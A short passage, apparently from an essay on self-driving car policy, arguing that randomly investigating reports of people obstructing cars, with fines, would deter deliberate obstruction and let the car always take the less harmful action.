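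The airport example suggests a safer place for the randomness, in the investigation that follows an incident. Kroll and colleagues describe how random tax audits leave every evader facing some risk of detection. A city could likewise fully investigate a random sample of obstruction reports, including those where nobody suffered damage. If a full investigation leads to a fine a quarter of the time, investigating one report in five makes *r* 5%, which is enough to deter the forced swerve when *F* is 5. The car could then always take the less harmful action.

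Deterring the man who blocks a car for amusement requires an *r* of 20%, so the city would have to investigate four reports in five. It could instead raise the fine to 20 and keep investigating one in five.
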